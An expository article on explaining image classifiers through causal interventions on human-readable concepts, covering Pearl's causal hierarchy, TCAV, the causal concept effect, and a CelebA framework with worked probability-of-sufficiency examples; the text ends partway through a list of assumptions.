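# Counterfactual explanation of machine-learning models by causal interventions on concepts: assumptions and how far they can be checked

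## What does it mean to explain a model by changing a concept?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as the label "young" or a credit score. In a modern neural network, the rule consists of many adjustable numbers, and people cannot tell from reading them why a photograph received one label and not another. Outsiders often cannot read them at all, because the model's owner lets them only submit inputs and see outputs. A black-box model is a trained model that people can query but whose inner workings the explanation does not use.

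Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. One common approach scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, so every pixel of a photograph gets a number. Few people can make much use of these numbers. Someone who asks why a classifier called a face young expects an answer about hair, skin or glasses, and concept-based methods give answers of this kind. A concept is a human-readable property of an input, treated as a variable that can take different values. The concept vocabulary is the set of concepts that explanations may use.

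Counterfactual explanation by concepts starts by asking whether a model's output would have differed if a given concept had been different. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this question to classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. In photographs of two people whom a classifier had labelled young, adding glasses changed neither label. For one of them, a man, turning the hair grey was enough to change the label to old.

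To get an answer like that, someone has to decide what else about the person changes along with the concept, produce a picture that shows all of these changes, and run the classifier on it. The vocabulary for describing these steps comes from causal inference.

### A small causal model

Suppose the vocabulary has three concepts: whether a person is young, has grey hair, and wears glasses. In a causal graph, each concept is a point, and an arrow runs from every cause to each of its direct effects. Here, arrows run from age to grey hair and to glasses. No arrow runs back to age because, for example, dyeing someone's hair grey does not make them older.

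The graph doesn't specify how strongly age affects hair colour, or for whom. In an invented example, half the population is young. Out of every 100 people, 50 keep dark hair at any age, 40 have grey hair only when they are old, and 10 have grey hair at any age. A person's group is an exogenous variable, written u, which is unobserved and stands for everything outside the graph that helps determine the concept's value. A structural function combines age and group to determine whether the person's hair is grey. Glasses are modelled in the same way, with 60% of old people and 20% of young people wearing them. The exogenous variables of different concepts are independent of one another. A structural causal model (SCM) consists of the graph, a structural function for each variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

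A concept-to-input mapping α produces the photograph x from the concepts z and the unmodelled factors w, so that x = α(z, w). The unmodelled factors are everything the vocabulary does not describe, such as background, lighting and pose. The model h then turns the photograph into an output ŷ. In this example, h is a crude classifier that returns "old" when the hair in the picture is grey and "young" otherwise. Bjøru and colleagues stress that a person's real age is distinct from the classifier's prediction of it, because age is a concept that helps cause the photograph, while the prediction is an effect of the photograph and may be wrong.

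An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. For example, do(glasses = yes) deletes the arrow from age to glasses in the graph and sets glasses to yes. Changing a variable can affect the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. Making a person old can therefore turn their hair grey, but turning their hair grey does not change their age.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

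In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A question about the toy classifier has a different kind of answer at each level.

Association concerns how likely y is when we observe x, written P(y | x). The toy classifier labels 40% of people with glasses as old, compared with 23% of people without them. Its label depends only on hair, and the gap arises because glasses and grey hair share a cause. Anyone who collected photographs and labels would find this gap, and might wrongly conclude that the label depends on glasses.

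The level of intervention concerns what would happen if someone set x to a chosen value, written P(y | do(x)). If we put glasses on everybody, the classifier labels 30% of them old, and if we take everybody's glasses off, it still labels 30% old, so glasses have no effect on the output. Pearl's own example is the effect of doubling a price in a shop. Past sales are not enough to determine this, because the price may have been high before for reasons that also changed how customers bought.

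A counterfactual concerns one particular case, looked at in hindsight: what would have happened to this same person under an intervention, with the exogenous variables kept as they were? Its signature is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, when in fact x′ and y′ occurred. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure of three steps for computing it:

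1. Abduction. Use what is known about the case to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables.
2. Action. Replace the structural function of the changed variable with the new value.
3. Prediction. Recompute everything downstream with the updated exogenous variables.

Suppose the classifier has labelled a dark-haired young woman young, and we ask whether it would have labelled her old had she been old. Of every 100 people, 10 are grey at any age, 40 go grey when old, and 50 stay dark. Her dark hair rules out the first group, so the probability that she belongs to the second is 40/90, or 44%. If we then set her age to old, her hair is grey with probability 44%, and the classifier would have labelled her old with the same probability. Making everyone in the population old would give 50%. The figure for her is about six points lower because it takes into account what we know about her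 from her photograph.

The difference can be much larger. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) imagines a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, each decided by its own fair coin toss. Striking a match leads to fire half the time. If we know there is no fire, the probability that a match would have started one falls to 1/3, because the absence of fire is some evidence against oxygen. If a single coin decides both oxygen and match, the absence of fire means there is no oxygen, and the probability falls to zero, even though striking a match in an experiment would still lead to fire half the time.

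Pearl argues that answering questions at a higher level requires information from that level or above. Statistics about who wears glasses cannot replace an experiment with glasses. Experiments cannot replace knowledge of the structural functions either, because we cannot give a patient a drug and also observe what would have happened to that patient without it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* states as a theorem that data at one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. In the toy population, suppose instead that 40 people in 100 never go grey, 50 go grey only when old, and 10 are grey only while young. This is biologically absurd, but it gives the same share of grey hair at each age, and so the same result in every survey and every experiment. The woman's probability, however, is now 50/90, or 56%. The earlier answer of 44% depends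 on the belief, based on knowledge of hair, that grey hair does not turn dark with age.

A trained model is in one respect easier to study than a patient, because anyone with access to it can run it on a photograph, alter the photograph and run it again without the model changing in between. Comparing the two outputs shows the effect of the alteration without any theory of how the model works. The difficulty is in determining how the concepts influence one another and what photograph they would have produced if one of them had been different.

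### Another use of the word "counterfactual"

Most of the literature on explainable AI uses "counterfactual explanation" in a simpler sense. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to give people subject to automated decisions something they could act on or contest. In their standard example, an applicant who was denied a loan on an annual income of £30,000 learns that the loan would have been approved with an income of £45,000. Under their definition, a counterfactual explanation describes a case in which the named variables have other values, all other variables stay the same, and the model returns a different score. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible.

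Finding one is an optimisation problem. For an input x and a desired output y′, the method searches for an alternative input x′ that minimises

λ(h(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance between the two inputs and λ sets how heavily to punish a wrong output. The method raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that adds up the absolute change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies, since it favours answers that change few features.

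The choice of distance strongly affects the explanation. They tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, and asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, one student's grade average would have had to change from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, which are grades no student has. With the recommended distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead. For the black students in the sample, the nearest input with an average prediction under this distance also had their race changed to white, which shows that the network's output depended on race.

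Wachter and colleagues use no causal model, and they acknowledge that their method in effect treats the variables as independent of one another. They defend this choice on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and that a statement about how a machine-learning model responds to inputs can be true whatever the causal structure of the world. This defence holds for the finding about race.

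Searching for the nearest input that gets a different output does not answer the question about the young woman, because making her old while holding all her other features constant leaves her hair dark. Similarly, an applicant who had earned £45,000 might also have had a different job and different debts, and the bank's model might have responded to those too. With photographs, the nearest input may also differ in scattered pixels that mean nothing to a human viewer. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that such inputs resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's prediction. Bjøru and colleagues call the output of such a search a contrastive explanation and keep "counterfactual" for the causal sense, which avoids confusion.

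Some researchers think that explanation without a causal model is a mistake. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) argues that explainable AI is causal inquiry, and offers a proof that the true structural causal model (SCM) is both sufficient and necessary for complete answers to six kinds of question about data, models and decisions. The necessity result is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that any two SCMs give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which almost immediately implies that a wrong SCM gives a wrong answer to some question. Karimi also allows that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. How much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what someone wants to learn from it, and a claim about what would have happened to a person had the person been different needs a great deal.

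### The causal concept effect

Concept-based explanation also began without causal models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely known early method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate a network's internal activations on example images of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random images. It takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the direction of the concept. The TCAV score for a class, such as zebra, is the share of that class's images for which a tiny step in this direction raises the network's score for the class.

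In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) identified a problem with scores of this kind. In a collection of street photographs, cars and bicycles might usually appear together, even though the classifier recognises bicycles well without any car in view. Editing the cars out would then barely change its output. Many explanation methods would still report "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle", because the two go together in the data. This is confounding, in which two things vary together for a reason other than one affecting the other.

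Their remedy was to define a concept's importance by intervention. For a concept z₀ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE(z₀, h) = E[h(x) | do(z₀ = 1)] − E[h(x) | do(z₀ = 0)]

where E stands for the average over all inputs that the image-generating process might produce. In words, it is the average change in the model's output when the concept is switched on rather than off. Medical statisticians would recognise the average treatment effect, with the concept as the drug and the classifier's output as the patient's response. In Pearl's scheme it belongs to the level of intervention, since it describes a population of images and no single one. Leave out the two do-operators, and the formula gives the plain difference in average output between images that have the concept and images that lack it, which is pure association.

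To show that the distinction matters, Goyal and colleagues built a controlled data set of images, each containing one horizontal or vertical bar in red or green. They trained a network to identify the bar's orientation. When the colours were evenly balanced, the causal concept effect of colour and its TCAV score were both correctly zero. The researchers then made 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars red. With enough training data, the network still learned to disregard colour, returning the same prediction for two images that differed only in the colour of the bar. The causal concept effect of colour was again zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible.

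Association alone would give a misleading measure of colour's effect here. If horizontal and vertical bars are equally common, 90% of the red bars are horizontal and 10% of the green ones are. A perfect classifier that never uses colour will then answer "horizontal" for 90% of red bars and 10% of green bars, a difference of 0.8 even though colour has no effect on its answers.

The reason TCAV failed is less clear. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably caused the error. Another possible reason is that the score counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a minute response to colour, if it went the same way on every image, would be enough for 1.0 without ever changing a label. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the training against many random batches of images and discarding concepts whose scores are not consistently different from 0.5. This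 would catch a meaningless direction but not a meaningful one that is merely correlated with the class. However, in their own controlled test, on pictures of objects with text captions, Kim and colleagues found that TCAV closely followed an approximate ground truth.

### Estimating the effect with a generator

Goyal and colleagues also considered changes that are harder to make than repainting a bar. One example was measuring the effect of a doctor's sex on a classifier that recognises doctors. The ideal experiment would replace every male doctor in the photographs with a woman in the same clothes and position, but no simple edit can do that, so they proposed using a second model to generate the altered pictures.

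They chose a conditional variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that builds an image from a code. "Conditional" means that both parts also receive labels, here the image's class and the value of the concept. They trained it on the classifier's training data and then estimated the concept's effect in two ways. In the first, which uses only the decoder, they drew a random code, decoded it once with the concept on and once with it off, ran the classifier on both images, and averaged the difference over many codes. In the second, they encoded a real photograph, decoded it with the concept flipped, and compared the classifier's outputs on the original and new images. The second method closely follows Pearl's three steps, with the encoder performing the abduction step, and it can be applied to an individual image.

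The researchers could change the concept directly in data sets they had assembled themselves, so they knew the true effect. Besides the bars, they used photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted a cut-out object. The percentages below show what share of the images in each of the two classes contain the concept (a red bar or the pasted object).

| Images | Share with concept | True effect | Decoder alone | Encoder and decoder | Plain difference | TCAV |
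|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
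| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The decoder alone stays within about 0.06 of the truth in every row, while the plain difference is always too large. TCAV scores are shares of images, so their distance from the truth is not an error in the same sense, but they hardly differ between a classifier that uses the concept and one that does not. On a third data set, of handwritten digits in thirteen colours, the decoder's estimates were within 0.003 of the truth and the plain differences were 1.6 to 2.1 times too large.

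The estimates in the encoder and decoder column are more worrying. In the heavily biased cases they are often half the true effect or less, and one is 0.04 when the true effect is 0.39. The same procedure did well on the coloured digits. One plausible cause of the errors is that the procedure compares a real image with a generated one, so flaws in the generated image affect only one side of the comparison. The errors matter because explaining a single decision would require this procedure.

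The tests were also easy for the generator. Changing a bar's colour, or adding one object of fixed size at a fixed place, is much simpler than changing the sex of a doctor. For natural photographs, Goyal and colleagues had no true values to compare with, so they used StarGAN, a separate image-editing network, as a substitute. They measured the effect of blonde hair on a classifier of men and women in CelebA. In the most biased sample, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.523, the decoder alone 0.585, and the encoder and decoder together 0.513. These estimates agree well, but the generators could share a mistake.

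Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the most likely error comes from training the autoencoder on the same confounded data as the classifier. When asked to generate a bicycle, it may also generate a car. They expected their approach to reduce confounding while "probably not removing it completely", and they say that the assumption that concepts are cleanly separated cannot be tested statistically. As partial checks, they proposed estimating two effects whose size is roughly known in advance. On the coloured digits, the class label itself had an effect of 0.152, where the upper limit was 0.2, and a dummy concept assigned by coin toss had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check would have indicated a problem, but passing the coin-toss check is weak evidence, because a random dummy is correlated with nothing and the risk comes from concepts that are correlated with others.

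Like this design, later causal methods treat concepts as causes of the input, use a trained generator in place of nature, and query a classifier. Bjøru and colleagues also mention Parafita and Vitrià, who in 2019 studied average effects of interventions using a causal graph over the concepts. Goyal and colleagues had no such graph. Their definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed, and they concede that this fails when concepts exclude one another. The assumption also matters when one concept causes another. Under their definition, age has an effect of exactly zero on the toy classifier that uses only hair, because everyone's hair stays the same. If hair instead responds to age as the graph specifies, the classifier labels 50% of people old when everyone is old and 10% when everyone is young, an effect of 0.4.

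## How does a causal graph over concepts produce an explanation?

Bjøru and colleagues supply the causal graph that Goyal and colleagues lacked, by feeding the output of a structural causal model (SCM) of the concepts into the image generator. When they intervene on age, they first use the SCM to work out how hair and glasses would change. They then generate a face with all of these changes and give only that image to the classifier.

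### The parts of the framework

Bjøru and colleagues assume nothing about how well the explained model h performs, because an explanation should also be correct for a model that makes mistakes. The models they explain are two classifiers they trained on CelebA. One labels faces as young or old, the other as attractive or not, and both are more than 80% accurate.

The framework needs both the mapping x = α(z, w) and its inverse, α⁻¹, which recovers z and w from an existing input. We use α⁻¹ to find out what a photograph shows before we change it, and α to turn the changed concepts back into a photograph, because h accepts only photographs. The unmodelled factors keep their values, so the new picture should have the same background, pose and lighting as the original.

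In the CelebA demonstration, z comes from the labels supplied with each photograph. As a shortcut, Bjøru and colleagues used the entire original photograph as w. For α, they used StarGAN, an image-editing network that Goyal and colleagues had used for comparison. StarGAN takes a photograph and a list of desired concept values, and returns an altered photograph that should have those values and otherwise stay close to the original. Since the original still shows the old concept values, StarGAN has to overwrite them.

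The SCM covers only the concepts. For each classifier, Bjøru and colleagues chose the labels, out of CelebA's 40, that correlated most with its predictions. The concepts for the age classifier are age, gender, make-up, grey hair and glasses. The researchers used a search procedure to look for dependent pairs of concepts in the data, and a large language model to choose the direction of each arrow. They departed from the data in places. For example, age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but they judged the correlation spurious and drew no arrow.

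Every step from the exogenous variables u to the classifier's output is deterministic, so given a photograph and its labels, only u is uncertain.

### The formula for a single case

Suppose we want to know whether the classifier would have labelled a young person old if the person had been old. Let a stand for the concept that we change (age), d for the concepts downstream of it (grey hair and glasses), and r for the rest (gender and make-up). A prime marks a new value. The probability that the output would have been y′ is

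P(ŷ_a′ = y′ | x, ŷ) = Σ_d′ P(d_a′ = d′ | a, d, r) · I(h(α(a′, d′, r, w)) = y′)

The subscript a′ means "under the intervention do(a = a′)". The sum runs over every combination d′ of values that the downstream concepts could take, and I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In practice, we list the four possible combinations of grey hair and glasses and use Pearl's three steps to find how probable each would be for this person. We then generate a picture for each combination, run the classifier on the pictures, and add up the probabilities of the combinations whose pictures it labels old.

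The probabilities depend on the person's concept values but not on w or the classifier's original output. The framework assumes that w is independent of the concepts, so the background of a photograph carries no information about whether someone would have gone grey. The original output adds no information either, because h computed it from the photograph and we already know what the photograph shows.

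The sum has only one term if nothing lies downstream of the changed concept. Grey hair has no outgoing arrows, so do(grey hair) produces a single picture, which the classifier either labels old or does not. The answer is then 0 or 1 and does not depend on the structural functions, which matter only for concepts that influence other concepts.

### Working out the grey-hair function by hand

In the SCM for the age classifier, age and gender cause grey hair. A rule for grey hair assigns a yes or a no to each of the four combinations of age and gender, so 2⁴ = 16 rules are possible. The exogenous variable for grey hair determines which rule applies to a given person. Bjøru and colleagues excluded implausible rules, such as one by which people have grey hair only while young, and gave five rules a probability above zero.

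| Rule: who has grey hair | Probability | Young woman | Old woman | Young man | Old man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.774 | no | no | no | no |
| Old men only | 0.151 | no | no | no | yes |
| Anyone old | 0.071 | no | yes | no | yes |
| All men, and old women | 0.003 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Everybody | 0.001 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Share with grey hair | | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.004 | 0.226 |

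Each entry in the bottom row is the sum of the probabilities of the rules with a "yes" in that column. We can also work backwards from the shares to the probabilities, because each rule gives grey hair to everyone who has it under the rule above, plus one more group. For example, the gap between old men (0.226) and old women (0.075) must be the probability of the rule "old men only", 0.151. Bjøru and colleagues chose the permitted rules so that exactly one set of probabilities would fit the data.

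A young woman without grey hair rules out "everybody" but is compatible with the other four rules, whose probabilities add up to 0.999. If we make her old, she has grey hair under "anyone old" and under "all men, and old women". The probability that she has grey hair is then (0.071 + 0.003)/0.999, or about 0.074.

For a young man without grey hair, we can also rule out "all men, and old women", which leaves three rules with a total probability of 0.996. If he were old, he would be grey under "old men only" and "anyone old", so the probability that he would be grey is (0.151 + 0.071)/0.996, or about 0.223.

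These answers barely differ from the shares of all old women and all old men with grey hair, 0.075 and 0.226. Almost no young person in the model is grey, so learning that a particular young person isn't grey tells us very little. The difference is larger when we make a grey-haired old man young. He stays grey only under the last two rules. Given that he is grey now, those rules have a combined probability of 0.004/0.226, or almost 2%, compared with 0.4% for young men in general. The probability is higher because his grey hair is some evidence that he is one of the rare men who would have had it at any age.

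All of these probabilities are lower than expected for human hair. According to the table, 77% of people never go grey, which Bjøru and colleagues attribute to the small number of grey-haired people in CelebA. They suggest giving more weight to domain knowledge if the explanations should match the general population.

### One woman's photograph

Bjøru and colleagues applied the formula to a photograph of a woman with make-up but neither grey hair nor glasses, whom the classifier had correctly labelled young. They generated four versions of her as an old woman. The probability of grey hair is 0.074, as above, and their reported result implies a probability of about 0.05 for glasses. Since the exogenous variables are independent, we can multiply the two probabilities.

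| Hair | Glasses | Approximate probability | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grey | No | 0.879 | Young |
| Grey | No | 0.070 | Old |
| Not grey | Yes | 0.047 | Old |
| Grey | Yes | 0.004 | Old |

The last three rows add up to 0.121, which is the probability that the classifier would have labelled her old if she had been old. In the most likely version of her older self, the classifier would have mislabelled her. If we ignore her present hair and eyesight and draw both from the distribution for old women with make-up, this probability is 0.137.

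Putting glasses on the two people from the earlier example did not change their labels, but making them old changed each label with probability 1. Bjøru and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on these photographs. This method marks the regions of an image that contributed most to a label, and it highlighted the man's chin and the area around the woman's eyes. Such a heat map doesn't show what about the chin mattered, or what change to it would have led to another label.

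*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) builds a similar pipeline without structural functions, using large pretrained models for every step, although it aims to generate counterfactual images and not to explain a classifier. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, lists concepts in an image and constructs a causal graph over them. The same model then proposes an intervention and determines which downstream concepts change and to what. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produces the counterfactual image, with extra guidance to keep the other concepts unchanged.

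This saves a lot of work, but it yields only one new set of concept values for each intervention and no probabilities. If a vision-language model gave the older version of the woman above grey hair, we would conclude that the classifier would certainly have labelled her old, and if it left her hair unchanged, we would conclude the opposite. The structural functions combine these two answers into 0.121.

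### Probability of sufficiency

The quantity 0.121 is a probability of sufficiency. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it for a cause and an outcome that are each either present or absent. Writing x and y for their presence and x′ and y′ for their absence, it is

PS = P(y_x | x′, y′)

or the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where neither occurred. Their example is a healthy person who was never exposed to some hazard, and the chance that exposure would have made that person ill. The counterpart is the probability of necessity, P(y′_x′ | x, y): the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. Lawsuits over liability often turn on this second quantity.

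Bjøru and colleagues treat an intervention on a concept as the cause and a changed label as the outcome. Here, "sufficient" means sufficient in a particular case. Grey hair was sufficient for the classifier to label one man old, given the rest of his face, but it may not change the label for another man.

If changing a yes-or-no concept is sufficient to reverse the label, then the concept's original value was necessary for the original label, everything else being equal. This may not hold when a concept has more than two values. If hair could be black, blond or grey, turning black hair grey might change the label from "young" to "old", while turning it blond might not. Grey would then be sufficient for "old" even though black was not necessary for "young".

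Statistics alone do not in general determine these counterfactuals either, even without confounding, but Tian and Pearl show which extra assumption solves the problem. An outcome is monotonic in a cause if introducing the cause never removes the outcome. If this holds and there is no confounding,

PS = (P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / (1 − P(y | x′))

For the grey-hair table, this formula gives (0.075 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), which is again 0.074, for women and (0.226 − 0.004)/(1 − 0.004), or 0.223, for men. These two answers therefore don't depend on the exact choice of five rules. We only need to assume that nobody loses their grey hair by growing old, and that nothing confounds age and hair among people of the same gender. Without the first assumption, monotonicity, the data would give only an interval.

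### Explanations for tables of data

Bjøru and colleagues take the form of their explanations from *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021). Each explanation names the case, the decision, an alternative decision, and a change that would have led to the alternative with some probability. For the woman in the photograph, it would read: "The classifier labelled this woman young; had she been old, it would have labelled her old with probability 0.121." An explanation could also leave out the number if the probability had to meet a set minimum, which may make it easier to read. Bjøru and colleagues prefer explanations that change few concepts, but they leave the search for the best one to future work. With yes-or-no concepts, the number of combinations to try doubles with each added concept.

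Galhotra and colleagues built a system called LEWIS for models that work on tables of data. One of their examples is an algorithm that approves loans. It rejected an applicant called Maeve, and according to LEWIS she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose of her loan had been furniture. This is a probability of sufficiency. The algorithm approved a loan for Irrfan, but according to LEWIS there was a 53% chance that it would have rejected him if his credit history had been worse, which is a probability of necessity.

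LEWIS needs no image generator because the inputs of such an algorithm already are things like savings and credit history. It doesn't need structural functions either. It uses a causal graph, records of past inputs and decisions, and the assumption of monotonicity. Let v′ be an applicant's actual value of some attribute and v a better one, let k be other facts about the applicant, and let c be variables that could confound the comparison, such as age and gender. The probability of sufficiency is then

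(Σ_c P(yes | c, v, k) · P(c | v′, k) − P(yes | v′, k)) / P(no | v′, k)

Suppose 100 people with a poor credit history apply, and the algorithm approves 30 of them. To estimate how many it would have approved if all 100 had had a good history, we take the approval rate among people with a good history in each age and gender group, and weight the rates by each group's share of the original 100. Suppose the estimate is 65. Monotonicity means that a better history never turns an approval into a rejection, so the 30 would still be approved. The other 35 must come from the 70 who were rejected, so the probability of sufficiency is 35/70, or 50%.

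Galhotra and colleagues tested the estimates on synthetic loan data, for which they knew the true causal model, and found them close to the true scores. When they changed the data so that monotonicity no longer held, the estimates stayed within 5% of the truth as long as fewer than a quarter of the people with a positive decision would have lost it through the supposed improvement. This is good evidence that the formula tolerates moderate violations of monotonicity, at least when the graph is right. Their tests on real data are weaker evidence because the true scores were unknown, so they judged the explanations by how well they fitted intuition and earlier studies, which an incorrect explanation can also do.

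Another limitation of doing without structural functions is that the formula can take into account only facts about a person that the changed attribute does not influence. If steady employment leads to higher savings, for example, LEWIS cannot use an applicant's present savings when it estimates the effect that steadier employment would have had for them. Bjøru and colleagues can use downstream facts, such as the woman's hair and glasses, because their structural functions allow them to draw inferences about u from those facts.

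### From single photographs to groups

To explain how a classifier treats a group, Bjøru and colleagues calculate the probability for each photograph and take the average. In their test set of 2,000 photographs, 1,505 showed people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young. Turning their hair grey changed the label to old for a share of 0.318, or about 480 of them. Adding glasses did so for 0.002 of the corresponding group, and removing make-up for none. Making young people old changed the label with an average probability of 0.972, so the woman with 0.121 was a rare exception.

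Grey hair was sufficient far more often for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). It also seemed to matter more for people with glasses. Among men, the figure was 0.814 with glasses and 0.559 without. Among women, it was 0.400 with glasses and 0.177 without. But only 43 men and 15 women had glasses, so the 0.400 represents six of the 15 women.

Bjøru and colleagues suggest that a figure as high as 0.318 could prompt a search for bias before anyone uses the classifier. The difference between men and women may mean that the classifier learned to rely on grey hair more in men, since in CelebA it is three times as common among old men as among old women. But the probability of sufficiency depends only on whether a change switches the output from one label to the other. If the classifier was already closer to labelling the men old, the same shift in its output would have changed more of their labels.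 The generated pictures with grey hair were also of poorer quality than the others, which Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results.

Among young people whom the attractiveness classifier had labelled unattractive, the most effective single change for women was removing a big nose, which was sufficient in 57.4% of cases. For men it was adding a pointy nose, at 30.6%. Some of the smaller effects are odd. For example, adding a five o'clock shadow changed the label to attractive for 13.9% of the women, which could be a quirk of the classifier or a side effect of the way StarGAN redraws a face.

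Bjøru and colleagues compared these results with TCAV, an older method that counts how often a small step in the direction of a concept raises the score for a class. The two methods disagree about whether arched eyebrows make the classifier more or less likely to label a man attractive. For men labelled unattractive who lacked arched eyebrows, the TCAV score for adding them was 0.977 out of 1, yet adding them changed the label in only 0.3% of cases. These two results are compatible, because a step can raise the score without changing the label. But removing arched eyebrows from the men who had them changed the label to attractive in 21.4% of cases, although the TCAV score for removing them was only 0.011. Bjøru and colleagues think that TCAV may have picked up other concepts that go together with arched eyebrows. Their own figures depend on StarGAN having changed only the eyebrows, and without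 a known true effect we cannot tell from this comparison which method is right.

### Total and direct effects

Bjøru and colleagues repeated some calculations as if the concepts were independent, changing the chosen concept and leaving all others as they were. For the woman whose photograph gave 0.121, the result is then 0.0, because only the top row of the table above remains. In that row she is old but has neither grey hair nor glasses, and the classifier labels the picture young.

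They also examined make-up, which in their graph for the attractiveness classifier influences whether a person appears to have a pointy nose and arched eyebrows. For young women without make-up whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding make-up was sufficient to change the label with a probability of 0.410 if the nose and eyebrows could change as a result, and 0.353 if they could not.

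The two calculations measure different effects. In Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the total effect of a variable is what happens when someone sets it to a new value and everything downstream responds. The natural direct effect is what happens when the variable changes but each variable in between keeps the value it would have had without the change. For a change from x* to x, with Z for the variables in between, the average natural direct effect on Y is

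E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

The difference between direct and total effects matters in law. In a hiring discrimination case, an American court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The court was asking about the direct effect of race. If race also affects people's chances of getting qualifications, and through them their chances of being hired, that influence is part of the total effect, but the employer is not being judged for it.

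Everyone in the make-up example starts with the label "unattractive", so the probability that the label changes is also the average change in the output. The total effect of make-up is therefore 0.410 and its direct effect 0.353. The remaining 0.057 arises through nose and eyebrows, either alone or in combination with the make-up. For age, the total effect across the whole group (0.972) is hardly larger than the direct effect (0.966). The classifier mostly responds to the aged face, and hair and glasses determine whether the label changes for only a few people, like the woman above.

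Direct effects are normally harder to measure than total effects. Pearl points out that an experimenter would have to observe the same patient twice, once without the treatment to learn how the variables between treatment and outcome behave, and once with it. For classifiers, direct effects are easier to measure, because the original photograph already shows the person's hair and glasses and we can run the classifier as often as we like. Both effects require a good image generator, but only the total effect requires structural functions.

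Bjøru and colleagues nevertheless recommend the total effect, because the direct effect depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary. If age is the only concept, its entire effect on the picture is direct. If grey hair and glasses are added, part of the effect passes through them. If the vocabulary included every visible sign of age, the direct effect of age would be zero. The classifier and the total effect would be the same in all three cases.

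This is a good reason to say what was held constant when reporting a direct effect. The total effect also depends on the population that the SCM describes. If women like the one in the photograph had a 50% chance of going grey instead of 7.4%, the probability that the classifier would have labelled her old would be about 0.53 instead of 0.121, even though the classifier and the four pictures would be the same. Because a total effect partly reflects how people age, the labels of the four pictures may be more useful to someone who wants to know only what the classifier responds to.

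For other purposes, the total effect is the right one to use. Galhotra and colleagues mention a newspaper investigation of an online shop that set its prices by how close a customer lived to competing stores. The algorithm did not use income, so income had no direct effect on the price, but poorer people tended to live farther from those stores and paid more. Similarly, in the synthetic loan data, age and sex affected the credit score only through savings and the status of the applicant's account. SHAP, a popular method for scoring the importance of inputs, gave age and sex scores near zero, while LEWIS detected their influence.

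Researchers also apply these distinctions inside a model. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) attach a new output stage to an existing network so that information reaches the output only through internal representations of concepts. This design makes the direct effect of the input, bypassing the concepts, zero. The total effect then splits into one part for each concept plus a remainder for their interactions. These are effects of the internal representations on the output. Rountree and colleagues make no claim about what would have happened if the world had been different, so they do not need a causal graph of how people age, but they also cannot answer the question about the woman in the photograph.

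### The assumptions

Anyone who accepts that the classifier would have labelled this woman old with a probability of 0.121 accepts all of the following:

- The unmodelled factors are independent of the concepts and stay the same when a concept changes.
- The vocabulary includes the concepts that can move an input across the classifier's decision boundary.
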